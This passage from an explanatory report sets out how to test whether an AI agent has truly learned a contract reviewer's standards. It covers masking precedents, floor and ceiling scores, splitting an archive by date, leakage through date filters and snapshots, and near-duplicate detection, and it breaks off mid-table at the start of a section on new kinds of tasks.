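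Changing a case so that the reason behind its precedent no longer applies is a better test of a learned standard than masking the precedent, because the precedent stays in memory and the agent has to notice that the reason no longer holds. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes replaying a stored case from solving an unseen variant of it, and recommends that evaluators check whether success depends on overlap between the answers.

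Some evidence suggests that agents follow precedents too closely. When Liu and colleagues added a record to the available history that was relevant to the request but showed the opposite action, the share of outputs that were worse than without any history rose from 13 to 19 per cent. Adding a near-duplicate of a useful record had hardly any effect. Qin and colleagues included a task in which a symmetry that had simplified earlier equations no longer held, to see whether agents would check it before using it again. They don't single out the results on that task, but in their logs from other tasks, very specific notes led Sonnet 4.6 to keep using a weaker type of model.

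Changed contracts can mislead in several ways. The reviewer may have had other reasons for refusing, so they have to judge the changed version themselves, preferably mixed in with other work. The edit may contradict the rest of the contract, for example if another clause still refers to unlimited liability. An agent could also pass by changing its verdict whenever a contract differs from the precedent, so the employer should include versions with an irrelevant change, such as a new supplier name, that should not affect the verdict.

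An agent may also repeat the old verdict because it overlooked the new clause. Suppose it does so on 8 of 30 changed contracts, and on 5 of the same 30 after the employer masks the matching records. Only the three additional repeats are evidence of recall. The agent's successes also need to be compared with its results when its memory is empty.

### The floor and the ceiling

The scores of 82 and 78 per cent are hard to interpret unless we also know what an agent could score without knowing the reviewer, and how high a score anyone could expect. The first of these reference scores is the floor, the agreement that comes from answering as a typical person would. The employer could measure it by having another competent reviewer judge the 100 contracts, or use the empty-memory agent as a cheaper substitute.

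An agent can also score well by knowing which verdict is most common. In the news experiment by Romanova and colleagues, always choosing the most common category was right 47.6 per cent of the time. Always choosing the user's most frequent category in the training data was right 67.5 per cent of the time, without reading the article. The model with the user's own history reached 79.4 per cent. An agent that knows a reviewer sends most contracts back knows something about that reviewer, but this doesn't give it a standard for judging a contract. Baseline scores can be high in other fields too. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* that models predicting people's personality scores sometimes did as well without those people's posts as with them.

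The second number is the retest ceiling, which is how often the reviewer agrees with their own earlier verdict when they judge the same contract again. Suppose the ceiling is 90 per cent and the floor is the empty-memory score of 70. The agent's raw score of 82 is then 12 points above the floor, or 60 per cent of the 20-point range. After masking, its score of 78 is 8 points above the floor, or 40 per cent of the range. Recall therefore accounts for 4 of the original 12 points, a third of the agent's apparent gain over the floor.

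An agent can score above the retest ceiling. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts and the reviewer departs from their settled view at random about 5 per cent of the time. Two of their verdicts on the same contract will then agree about 90 per cent of the time, because either verdict can be a slip. An agent that always gave the settled view would match a single past verdict about 95 per cent of the time. The ceiling can be too high if the reviewer remembers the first verdict. A long gap between the two reviews makes this less likely, but the reviewer's standards may change in the meantime.

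Recall can push agreement above even that 95 per cent, because the stored verdicts include the reviewer's mistakes. In the example, the agent agreed with the reviewer on 29 of the 30 matched contracts, or 97 per cent, but with so few contracts that is only a hint. The contracts on which the reviewer changed their mind at the retest are more informative. If the agent gives the old verdict on those with its full memory and the new one after masking, it was copying a decision the reviewer no longer stands by.

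## Does splitting the archive by date prevent leakage?

Masking removes leaks one case at a time, while a temporal split should prevent many of them in advance. The employer gives the agent the reviewer's work up to a certain date and tests it on later work, so the agent can't look up a verdict that nobody had written by then. But this works only if every carrier contains exactly what it contained on that date, and sorting files by date isn't enough to ensure that.

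### Four ways to divide an archive

A random split ignores dates. The employer draws the test cases from the whole archive and gives the agent the rest. Suppose the archive includes these events:

- *3 February*: Norvane sends a hosting agreement with uncapped liability.
- *10 February*: The reviewer refuses it.
- *2 June*: The reviewer refuses another supplier's agreement and comments, "Same problem as Norvane in February."

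If the employer draws 100 of the 400 reviews at random and Norvane is among them, there is a 75 per cent chance that the June review is in the agent's memory. If it is, the agent can find the February verdict in a comment written four months later, which an assistant working in February could not have seen.

Another method, used by researchers with data on many people, is to hold out each person's latest record for testing and let the system learn from all the others. A single reviewer has only one latest review, so the employer would more likely hold out the latest contract from each supplier. If Norvane's latest contract came in February and another supplier's in June, the agent may still have records from March to May when it judges Norvane's February contract.

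With a single cut-off date, such as 1 January, the agent gets all earlier records, and the test contains all later cases. The survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes splits that follow the order of events as a more realistic approximation of actual use.

Moving cut-offs repeat this procedure. The agent judges January's contracts with its memory as of 31 December, February's with its memory as of 31 January, and so on. This comes closest to normal use, in which the memory keeps growing, but the employer needs a copy of the memory for each month and has to retrain any fine-tuned model each time. Few researchers do this. *On Challenges of Evaluating Recommender Systems in Offline Setting* counted 88 recommender papers from 2020 to 2022, of which 30 used a random split and four used windows that move forward.

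### Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender researchers have studied these splits closely because their data consists of dated choices by many people. In *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2021) used ten years of film ratings, Yelp reviews and two kinds of Amazon reviews. They held out each user's last choice and tested four recommenders on the last choices that fell in year 5. They first trained the recommenders on data up to the end of that year, then added year 6, year 7 and so on.

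When the training data included later years, all four recommenders suggested items that did not yet exist when the user made the choice. On the Amazon music data, one recommender trained on all ten years included 1,980 such items in 829 lists of 20, about 12 per cent of its recommendations. The problem was much smaller elsewhere. On the film data, another recommender included only four such items in more than 63,000 recommendations.

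Adding the later data lowered accuracy by as much as 38 per cent or raised it by as much as 90 per cent, depending on the recommender and the dataset. Hindsight may not explain all of the largest increase, since the full Amazon music data was six times the size of the data up to year 5, and more data often helps. The decreases mean that an employer can't assume later records will only raise the agent's score. If the reviewer became stricter in June, an agent that has read the June reviews may refuse a contract that the reviewer signed in February.

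Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) found in *Time to Split* that 77 per cent of 75 recent papers on predicting a user's next choice still held out each user's last choice for testing. To test whether this affects comparisons between systems, they ranked 320 configurations of three recommenders on eight datasets. The reference ranking came from a split at a single cut-off date, after which the recommender predicted each choice in turn, given the user's earlier choices. They compared the rankings from other splits with this one using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated.

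Holding out the last item scored 0.71, meaning that about one pair of configurations in seven came out in the opposite order from the reference. Testing one choice per user after the cut-off scored 0.83 when that choice was the user's last and 0.91 when it was picked at random. But when the researchers compared only the best version of each recommender, holding out the last item gave much the same order as the reference. The choice of split therefore matters more to an employer comparing many similar versions of a checklist than to one comparing two very different agents.

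### How LaMP and LongLaMP order a person's history

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) offers two splits of its benchmark. One puts different people in the training and test sets to measure how well a system handles new users. The other sorts each person's records by date and uses the newest as test cases and the older ones as the history the model can search. Liu and colleagues used the second split in their experiments with swapped records.

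*LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to longer texts such as emails, abstracts and product reviews. Each person's newest document goes into the test set, the second newest into validation and the third newest into training. Everything older forms the person's history. In a fourth task, writing Reddit posts on a given topic, the researchers assigned posts at random because the data had no dates. A user's history in that task may include a follow-up to the post the model has to write, so its scores are weaker evidence about future writing.

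Both benchmarks order each person's records separately, without a shared cutoff date. A model trained on many users' documents may therefore learn from one person's later work before it is tested on another person's earlier case. The leak in the experiment by Ji and colleagues arose this way, because each user's own history stopped before the test choice but similar users' histories did not. The same problem occurs with a single reviewer if the memory includes colleagues' records.

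### Cases that straddle the cut-off

Suppose the cut-off is 1 January. A contract arrives on 10 December, the reviewer emails the sales team on 20 December to say that the liability clause looks unacceptable, and the reviewer rejects the contract on 15 January. If the employer sorts cases by verdict date, this is a test case, but the email predicting its verdict is in memory. If the employer sorts by arrival date, the case goes into memory along with its January comments, which may mention test cases.

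The remedy is to leave such cases out of both parts, along with all their records. A gap between the cut-off and the test also helps, because some cases begin before anyone opens a file. Sales staff may discuss terms with a supplier for weeks before the contract arrives, so the employer could start the test with contracts that arrive from 1 March. This makes the test slightly too hard, since the agent's memory is already two months out of date when the test starts.

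The end of the test period also needs care. If the employer runs the test on 30 June with every contract that already has a verdict, it leaves out those still under negotiation, which are probably harder. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found a similar fault in tests that ask models to predict events that have already happened. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one dataset were there only because the event had happened early. For example, a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 could be settled by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. The employer can avoid this fault by choosing contracts by arrival date and waiting until all of them have verdicts.

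### Old dates on new text

A file can contain text written after its creation date. The reviewer might start a note on hosting suppliers in October and add "Norvane: refused, uncapped liability" in February. A filter on creation dates would let the agent see the February addition. A filter on last-modified dates would remove too much, because correcting a comma in February would exclude an October note that the agent should have had.

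The best evidence on such filters comes from forecasting tests, in which researchers use a search engine's date filter to hide later pages from the model. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 393 questions from a forecasting site. Google's filter let through at least one page with major later information for 71 per cent of the questions, and at least one that directly revealed the answer for 41 per cent. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81 and 55 per cent.

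Some pages had changed since publication, such as a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Others had old text beside a list of current headlines, or showed the wrong date. A few revealed the answer by omission, such as a timeline of the US-Iran conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

The researchers then had a model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that contained strong or direct leaks. Since every question had a known leak, the difference shows how much leaks help when they occur, not their average effect.

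Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, saved what search services returned while prediction-market questions were still open, then repeated the searches for 60 of the questions after the outcomes were public. Even with date filters, the new results all but stated the outcome for 43 to 92 per cent of the questions, depending on the service, compared with 10 per cent for the saved results. That 10 per cent consisted mostly of false alarms or facts that were already public. Only 37 per cent of the documents they collected had a date. They therefore use the time of retrieval, not the date of publication, as the limit on what an agent could have known.

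Splitting by date should work better on an office archive than on the web, because document systems record most edits. But later information can still leak in similar ways. Norvane's absence from the current list of approved suppliers reveals something about it, and an old contract summary may display the contract's present status.

### A snapshot of every carrier

The remedy for misdated text is a snapshot of each carrier as it stood on the cut-off date. For the memory store, this can be a backup from that day or a store rebuilt, along with its summaries, from the versions of the text that existed then.

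In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) built such an archive for forecasting. They used the last revision of each relevant Wikipedia article before the date and news pages crawled before it. They ranked search results using statistics from the archive alone, because a ranking can leak later knowledge even if every document is old. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, probably because of the later pandemic. In the contract store, a search tool that promotes frequently opened files would favour files people consulted after the Norvane dispute, so the employer should switch that feature off.

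Snapshots work much better than date filters, though not perfectly. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reports that a snapshot service returned none of 1,100 test items created after their cut-offs, but four of 600 sampled search sessions contained later or undatable content. A model forecasting 150 events from the snapshots did about as well as the betting market had at the time. With only a publication-date filter, it beat the market by 0.052 on the Brier score, a margin large enough to suggest leakage. The snapshot service still slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent later.

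The reviewer's checklist can leak information from the later reviews because the colleague who wrote it had read all 400. Instruction files like this are easy to overlook because they don't seem tied to a date. The employer should use the last version saved before the cut-off. If there is none, someone who hasn't seen the later reviews can write a new checklist from the earlier ones. The employer also has to retrain any adapter using only records from before the cut-off.

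The same cutoff date has to apply to colleagues' records. If the store stops taking in the reviewer's own files on 31 December but keeps taking in the purchasing team's messages, it may contain a February message that reads "Legal turned down Norvane."

An employer that has no old versions of the carriers can't reliably reconstruct the past, but it can copy every carrier today and test the agent on contracts that arrive from now on. This is the safest temporal split, because nobody knows the verdicts yet. The reviewer must decide each contract before seeing what the agent decided. The drawback is that collecting 100 test cases takes just over a year at eight contracts a month.

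### The base model's own cut-off

A snapshot of the carriers doesn't affect what the base model learned in its original training, so a date split needs two cut-offs, one for the memory and one for the model's training data. Wang, Wang and Deng note that no search environment can remove what a model learned in training, so their test date has to follow the training cut-offs of the models they evaluate.

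The model's training data may contain related public facts even if it doesn't include the private reviews. If Norvane went bankrupt in May, a model trained in the summer may advise against its February contract. That raises the model's agreement with the reviewer if the reviewer refused the contract, and lowers it if the reviewer signed with no way of knowing about the bankruptcy.

The cut-off dates that developers publish are only approximate. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cut-off of October 2023. When they told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the date of a summit held in the middle of that month, although it could have guessed the date from earlier reports. They suggest using the model's release date as the limit, or leaving a few months after the published cut-off. Even the release date isn't completely safe, because a developer may later add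 facts to the model's system prompt.

Telling the model to ignore later knowledge is not a substitute. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this instruction with nine models on 470 forecasting questions, comparing questions settled before each model's cut-off with those settled after it, and concluded that the instruction doesn't work.

If T is the date of the snapshot, g the length of the gap and R the model's release date, the earliest safe arrival date for a test case is

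max(T + g, R)

An employer who switches to a model released in September would therefore have to replace test contracts from the spring. The risk of keeping an obscure private contract is small, but the employer should remove a dispute that was in the news.

### When the reviewer has changed

Suppose the employer has dealt with all of this, and the agent agrees with the reviewer on 70 of 100 contracts from after the cut-off. On 100 contracts from before it, with the matching records still in memory, the agent agreed on 82. Recall may not explain the whole difference, because the reviewer's standards may also have changed. If they did, even an agent that had learned the old standards perfectly would disagree with the reviewer on some of the later contracts.

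Researchers often assume that people change over time but don't measure how much. Wang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Isolated Behaviors*, give recent records more weight. In a history of 100 records, the newest counts about 19 times as much as the fiftieth. Results from Salemi and colleagues offer slight support for favouring recent work. On their film-tagging task, a model shown the user's most recent record chose the right tag 54.9 per cent of the time. When it saw the most similar record instead, it was right 53.3 or 53.9 per cent of the time, depending on the search method.

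Gusak and colleagues found a much larger effect on one beauty-product dataset, where retraining a recommender with the latest data raised its score from 0.022 to 0.040. They attributed the increase to shifts in preferences and to the additional training data, but did not measure the two effects separately. None of these results shows how quickly a contract reviewer's standards change.

The employer can find out by asking the reviewer to judge the 100 old contracts again, as if they had arrived today and without seeing the earlier verdicts. The agent doesn't need to run again, because its masked verdicts from the earlier test can be compared with both sets of judgments. The results might look like this:

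| Contracts | Agent's memory | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut-off | Matching records included | Original verdicts | 82% |
| Before the cut-off | Matching records masked | Original verdicts | 78% |
| Before the cut-off | Matching records masked | Today's verdicts | 71% |
| After the cut-off | As of the cut-off | Reviewer's verdicts | 70% |

As before, recall accounts for about 4 points, based on masking. Changes in the reviewer's judgment account for about 7 more, the drop from 78 to 71, because the contracts and the agent's answers are the same and only the verdicts differ. The last point may come from differences between the old and new contracts. If the agent had matched today's verdicts on 77 contracts instead of 71, changes in judgment would explain only 1 point, and the new contracts would have to be harder or different in some other way to explain the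 rest. The 70 per cent may still include some recall, because a supplier's yearly agreement can appear on both sides of any cut-off date.

With 100 contracts, these figures are rough. If the 7-point difference consists of 11 matches lost and 4 gained, its standard error is about 4 points. If the reviewer's reasons for most of the changed verdicts concern payment terms, the reviewer probably has a new standard for them. Changes scattered across unrelated clauses look more like the ordinary inconsistency that the retest ceiling measures.

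As in any retest, remembering the old verdicts would hide some of the change in a reviewer's judgment, while knowing how a contract turned out would exaggerate it. Sun adds that the same person may choose differently because the alternatives have changed. For example, a reviewer who once accepted a liability cap of 100 per cent of annual fees may now refuse it because other suppliers offer 200 per cent. Only the reviewer can explain whether the different choice reflects a new standard or a change in the market.

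If the standard did change, moving cut-offs can show whether the agent catches up. Suppose the reviewer relaxed the rule on payment terms in March. With monthly cut-offs, agreement on contracts decided by payment terms should fall in March and recover over the following months as new verdicts enter the memory. If it doesn't recover, the search may still be returning mostly old reviews, and the employer can mark those as superseded. Models don't necessarily make this adjustment unaided. *Know Me, Respond to Me* tested chatbots on simulated users whose preferences changed over up to 60 sessions, and found that the chatbots struggled to follow a user's current profile.

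## How are duplicate and near-duplicate cases found, and which should be removed?

A supplier may send the same agreement every year, so it can appear on both sides of a split by date. The employer therefore also has to look for cases that resemble each other. A contract archive usually has many. Suppliers write agreements from templates, and the reviewer may see five drafts of one agreement before anyone signs it. Clauses on confidentiality or governing law are nearly the same in most contracts, and the reviewer may answer them with the same pasted comment.

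Large text collections contain near-duplicates. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched four collections used to train language models. Many of the near-duplicates differed only in names, products and dates, such as advertisements for flights between different airports. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, found different versions of the same file, settings files with different values, and boilerplate among code duplicates.

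### Comparing the wording

The check that needs the least computation finds exact copies. Software normalises each text, with steps such as removing capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces, then computes a short code called a hash. Identical texts have identical hashes, but changing even a date produces a different hash, so the check misses near-duplicates. Repeats had been removed from RealNews, a collection of news articles, using hashes of each article's first 100 characters. Lee and colleagues still found that 14.4 per cent of the articles set aside for validation had a near-duplicate in the training data.

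To find partial copies, software can compare short word sequences. If A and B are the sets of sequences in two texts, their Jaccard similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of sequences found in both texts divided by the number found in either. Take these two clauses:

> The customer may end this agreement on 30 days notice

> The customer may end this agreement on 90 days notice

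Each clause has eight three-word sequences. The clauses share five, and the other three in each contain the number, so J = 5 / (5 + 3 + 3) = 0.45. With single words instead of three-word sequences, J = 9/11 = 0.82. A threshold for J therefore means little unless the employer also states the sequence length. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that the results of two well-known contamination searches aren't directly comparable because the searches used different sequence lengths and normalisation.

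In this example, the method can match two clauses that have different verdicts, because the reviewer may accept 30 days and refuse 90. It can also miss a paraphrase. "The client can leave with a month's warning" means much the same as the first clause but shares no three-word sequence with it.

J also understates the overlap between texts of very different lengths. If an email contains 100 sequences and all of them also occur in a contract with 5,000, J is only 0.02. It is better to measure the share of the email's sequences that occur in the contract, here 100 per cent, or to look for long shared passages, as in the search for copied strings in the Dennett model's answers. Unrelated contracts can also look like duplicates because they share pages of standard clauses. *IronLLM* (2026) gives rare five-word sequences more weight than common ones, which would help here.

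Comparing every pair of texts takes too long in a very large archive. MinHash estimates J, the Jaccard similarity of two texts, faster. The software assigns a random number to each possible word sequence and records the smallest number in each text. Every sequence in either text is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two texts' minimums match only if that sequence is in both, so the probability of a match is J. The software repeats this with many different numberings, and the share that produce a match is the estimate of J.

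Lee and colleagues arranged 9,000 such numbers in 450 groups of 20 and examined a pair of documents further if all 20 numbers matched in at least one group. A pair passes with probability

1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The probability that MinHash flags two documents as possible duplicates depends on their Jaccard similarity, J. It is 99.5 per cent when J is 0.8, 30 per cent when J is 0.7 and less than 2 per cent when J is 0.6. MinHash therefore misses everything that J misses, plus some borderline pairs. Most employers won't need MinHash for one person's archive, because they can compare every pair directly. Allamanis's software did this for 112,000 program files in five hours on one machine.

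### Comparing the meaning

Embeddings can find texts that say the same thing in different words, which a search for shared wording can miss. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues had a language model reword benchmark questions until such a search no longer found them, then trained other models on the reworded questions. The accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 28.7 to 95.3 per cent. They trained it on a reworded version of the whole test, so an accidental leak would normally have a smaller effect.

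Yang and colleagues tested methods for finding reworded questions on 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of duplicates it finds with the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates (1 is perfect). Matching ten-word sequences scored 0 on the reworded questions. One embedding model, with the same threshold for every subject, scored 0.985 on sociology and 0.111 on US history.

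No single threshold suited every subject, because unrelated questions resemble each other more in some subjects than in others. The same is probably true of contracts. Two unrelated hosting agreements may be more alike than two versions of a negotiated settlement, so the employer may need a different threshold for each type of contract.

The most reliable method uses embeddings to find candidate pairs and then has a language model or a person judge each one. GPT-4 scored between 0.94 and 1 as the judge on Yang and colleagues' knowledge questions, but that test used random pairs, which are easy to reject. Spiesberger and colleagues gave their judge a harder test, with pairs of programming problems that embeddings had already found similar. It recognised at least 96 per cent of the equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted at most 5.5 per cent of the non-duplicates. On one benchmark, though, it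 missed 30 per cent of the pairs in which one problem was part of the other. In contract work, this kind of overlap might occur when a long review of a framework agreement also settles the disputed point in Norvane's contract.

Spiesberger and colleagues' results also suggest looking beyond the closest match. Only 28.4 per cent of the problems in the CodeForces benchmark had a duplicate as their closest match, but 75.9 per cent had one among the top 100 matches from each training dataset. Published filters, which mostly compare wording, each removed at most 6.5 per cent of the confirmed duplicates. The developers had already filtered this training data, so the easiest duplicates may have been gone, but an employer relying on such filters would miss the kind that remained.

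But not everything that looks similar should be removed. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and its accuracy rose from 66 to about 86 per cent. When they used the most similar training items that weren't duplicates, accuracy stayed between 65 and 69 per cent. This is good evidence that sharing a subject with a test case isn't enough to reveal its answer.

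The judge should therefore be asked whether someone who had read the stored record, and knew nothing else about the reviewer, could work out the verdict on the test contract. This is a narrower question than whether the two cases are similar. People can make similar judgments fairly consistently. In Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, annotators agreed in 93 of 100 cases on whether a test question had a paraphrase in the training data.

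*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts a match only if there is an overlap of at least 30 per cent in eight-word sequences and the correct answer is present. This rule works less well with contracts. If the employer removes a test contract when its closest precedent has the same verdict but keeps it when the verdict differs, copying the precedent will fail on every such contract that remains, and any agent that follows precedent will score too low. It is better to decide by content alone and record separately whether the verdicts match.

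### Keeping a whole matter on one side

Records can be linked without looking alike. A grouped split keeps all the records of a matter together, so the agent gets either all of them or none. The employer can group records by the matter numbers used to build the memory store, add linked email threads, and merge any groups that contain near-duplicates of each other before dividing the groups between the agent and the test. Hirota and colleagues similarly kept other ideas from the same patent out of the prompt.

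Grouping prevents much of the overlap between training and test data, but not all of it. In one large collection of Java code, Allamanis estimated that 24.1 per cent of test files would have a near-duplicate in the training data after a random split by file, compared with 8.9 per cent after a split by project. Programmers copy code between projects, just as reviewers copy comments between matters, so the employer still needs to search for near-duplicates.

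Merging can also go too far. If contract A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one group, even if A and C have little in common. With enough shared boilerplate, such chains could join half the archive. Comparing only the disputed clauses makes this less likely, but someone should still read the largest groups.

A grouped split can conflict with a split by date. A grouped split keeps last year's and this year's Norvane agreements together, while a split by date puts last year's in the agent's memory and this year's in the test. The employer should remove one of the two to test the standards claim, but can keep both to test the matching claim.

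### Searching every carrier

An employer who compares the test only with the obvious training material can miss most of the overlap. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that its researchers checked their other training sources against the test but skipped a pool of logic problems that they assumed was used only for evaluation. Of the 450 logic questions in the test, 175 shared a 13-word sequence with training data from that pool. Removing those questions changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points.

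The employer should therefore compare each held-out contract with the checklist, the correction log, the memory store and its summaries, the adapter's training documents and any records from colleagues. It should compare passages rather than whole documents, because one line of a checklist barely affects the similarity of two whole documents. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) describes a suitable method for a model that searches a text store while it writes. The researchers cut the test text into pieces of up to 64 tokens, found the ten closest passages in the store for each piece, and measured the longest run of tokens the piece shared with those passages.

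*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that discussions can still point to an answer after exact copies are gone, so the search should also cover the reviewer's comments and verdict.

Near-duplicates in fine-tuning data can increase memorisation even when no single version appears often. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted invented 100-token passages into books and fine-tuned a model on the books. They measured how well the model's predictions distinguished these passages from ones it hadn't seen, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.59 when a passage appeared once, 0.90 when it appeared ten times verbatim, and 0.87 when the repeats each had four tokens replaced. An employer who removes exact copies but leaves ten yearly versions of an agreement may therefore reduce memorisation very little.

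### Should routine repeats stay in the test?

Some of the reviewer's work is repetitive. If a third of the contracts that arrive each year are renewals with new dates, removing every renewal makes the test less representative of that work and probably harder. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy test items are more likely than hard ones to appear in training data, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates.

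The argument for strict removal is that repeats can hide an inability to handle anything new. Lewis and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of the test questions in three sets of factual questions had a paraphrase in the training data, although none had an exact copy. They then scored several systems separately by type of overlap. These are the percentages of correct answers on Natural Questions:

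| System | All questions | Paraphrase in training data | Only the answer in training data | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that searches Wikipedia | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Model that answers from its weights | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup of the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The lookup only returns the stored answer to the most similar question, yet its overall score matched the second model's. The employer should run the same baseline by giving each test contract the verdict of its closest precedent. If this baseline agrees with the reviewer on 80 of 100 contracts, the agent's agreement on 82 is poor evidence that it has learned any standards.

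The argument for keeping repeats is that a test should resemble the work the agent will do. Allamanis recommends removing duplicates only if the tool won't be given them in use. They don't belong in a test of software that suggests the next word of code, because programmers usually paste duplicated code rather than type it. But the developers of a tool that restores readable names to scrambled code told Allamanis that their users' submissions often contained widely used libraries the tool had seen before. Recognising those libraries is part of that tool's job, as recognising a renewal is part of the contract agent's.

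Grocery recommendation is another example of repetitive work. Li, Jullien and colleagues (2021) found in *A Next Basket Recommendation Reality Check* that between 19 and 60 per cent of the items in customers' next baskets were repeat purchases, depending on the dataset. On the dataset with the most repeats, ten suggestions from one of the stronger systems captured 55 per cent of the repeat purchases but only 0.2 per cent of the new ones. The 0.2 per cent partly reflects a sensible strategy, since nearly all the system's suggestions were items the customer had bought before. Still, the overall score would badly mislead a shop that wanted to introduce customers to new products.

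The first argument is right about the standards claim, and the second is right about the matching claim. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) similarly treats earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets a system reach its score without the claimed ability. Copies of the test case itself should be excluded from both tests.

### Reporting agreement by similarity

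The employer can serve both purposes by reporting agreement separately for contracts with different degrees of similarity to their closest stored case. Suppose the 100 contracts, with nothing removed from memory, give these results:

| Similarity to closest stored case (J) | Contracts | Agreement in this band | Agreement after removing this band and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 18 | 100% | 78% of 82 |
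| 0.6 to 0.8 | 12 | 92% | 76% of 70 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 85% | 72% of 50 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 24 | 75% | 69% of 26 |
| Below 0.2 | 26 | 69% | |

The last column shows that the same agent's score depends on the threshold, ranging from 82 per cent with nothing removed to 69 per cent with the strictest threshold. An employer who sees these figures before choosing a threshold can easily pick one that gives the result they want. To set the threshold beforehand, someone can judge a sample of pairs from each band and find the similarity above which the stored case usually reveals the verdict.

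*From Zero to Hero* (2026), a study of Armenian language models, shows that the number of matches can depend heavily on the length of the word sequence searched for. None of its 50 science questions shared an eight-word sequence with the training data, but 15 shared a five-word sequence. The researchers attributed these matches to ordinary scientific phrasing, which is plausible because no question shared more than 5.9 per cent of its five-word sequences. The model had answered all 50 questions correctly, so removing the 15 would have shortened the test by 30 per cent without changing the model's percentage score.

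The employer can also use the bands to estimate agreement on a different mix of work. In the example, agreement is 97 per cent on the 30 contracts with a similarity of at least 0.6 and 76 per cent on the other 70. If only 10 per cent of next year's contracts have such a close precedent, expected agreement is about 78 per cent (0.1 × 97 + 0.9 × 76). If half do, it is about 86 per cent. The employer can reasonably estimate that share by counting how many recent contracts had a close precedent on the day they arrived.

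A low-similarity band can still contain copying. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* reported that a model's text store still improved predictions on passages that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the closest stored text, and presented this as a sign that the model could generalise. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) then examined individual tokens and found that where five tokens in a row matched a retrieved passage, the model's prediction loss was 6 per cent of its loss on tokens without overlap. This suggests that the model was copying even from short matches. A verdict is even shorter than these matches, so the employer should also have a judge read the closest records in the lowest band.

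Strict thresholds quickly shrink the test set. The standard error of the agent's score is about 4 points with 100 contracts, but about 9 with the 26 that remain under the strictest threshold. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* had to drop 782 of 1,326 logic questions. The agent also tends to succeed or fail on contracts in the same group together, so 26 contracts from ten suppliers provide less evidence than 26 from 26 different suppliers. If many of the test contracts use one supplier's template, the employer can give each of the template's c versions a weight of 1/c, as Allamanis suggests for duplicates, so that the template counts once.

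Masking the matching records instead of dropping the case avoids most of this loss. Lee and colleagues similarly kept duplicates in the test set and removed them from the training data.

Another option is to reword the test cases and see whether the score falls. Rewording can itself make a question harder, so *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) subtracts the fall in an uncontaminated model's score. But *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models also often get a reworded question right after failing the original, so sensitivity to wording can look like contamination. Rewording is also a weak test for the contract agent, because a search by meaning can still find the precedent, and a small change of wording can alter what a clause requires.

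## Does the agent follow the person's standards on new kinds of tasks?

Even after the employer removes every near-duplicate, the test still consists of a familiar kind of contract. An agent that has read 300 of the reviewer's hosting agreements may have learned that the reviewer nearly always objects to the liability clause, and it can then get the next one right without having learned the reason for the objection. To find out whether the agent has learned the standard, the employer has to give it tasks it can't get right by repeating the reviewer's usual answers.

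### What makes a task new

A task is of a new kind if three things are absent from every carrier:

- the case itself
- near-duplicates of the case
- the type of task, together with the answers the person usually gives.

The standard itself has to be in the archive, or the agent has nothing to transfer. Suppose the reviewer has refused uncapped liability in dozens of service contracts because the company can't budget for a cost without a limit, and the archive contains no leases. The employer then gives the agent an office lease that makes the tenant pay for all repairs to the building, whatever they cost. The lease has the same fault as the refused contracts but shares almost no wording with them. If the agent objects to it for the reviewer's reason, that is much better evidence that it learned the standard than if it refused another service contract.

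Tasks can be new to different degrees. Each of these steps leaves the contract agent less to reuse than the one above it:

| Step | Example | What the agent can still reuse |
|---|---|---|
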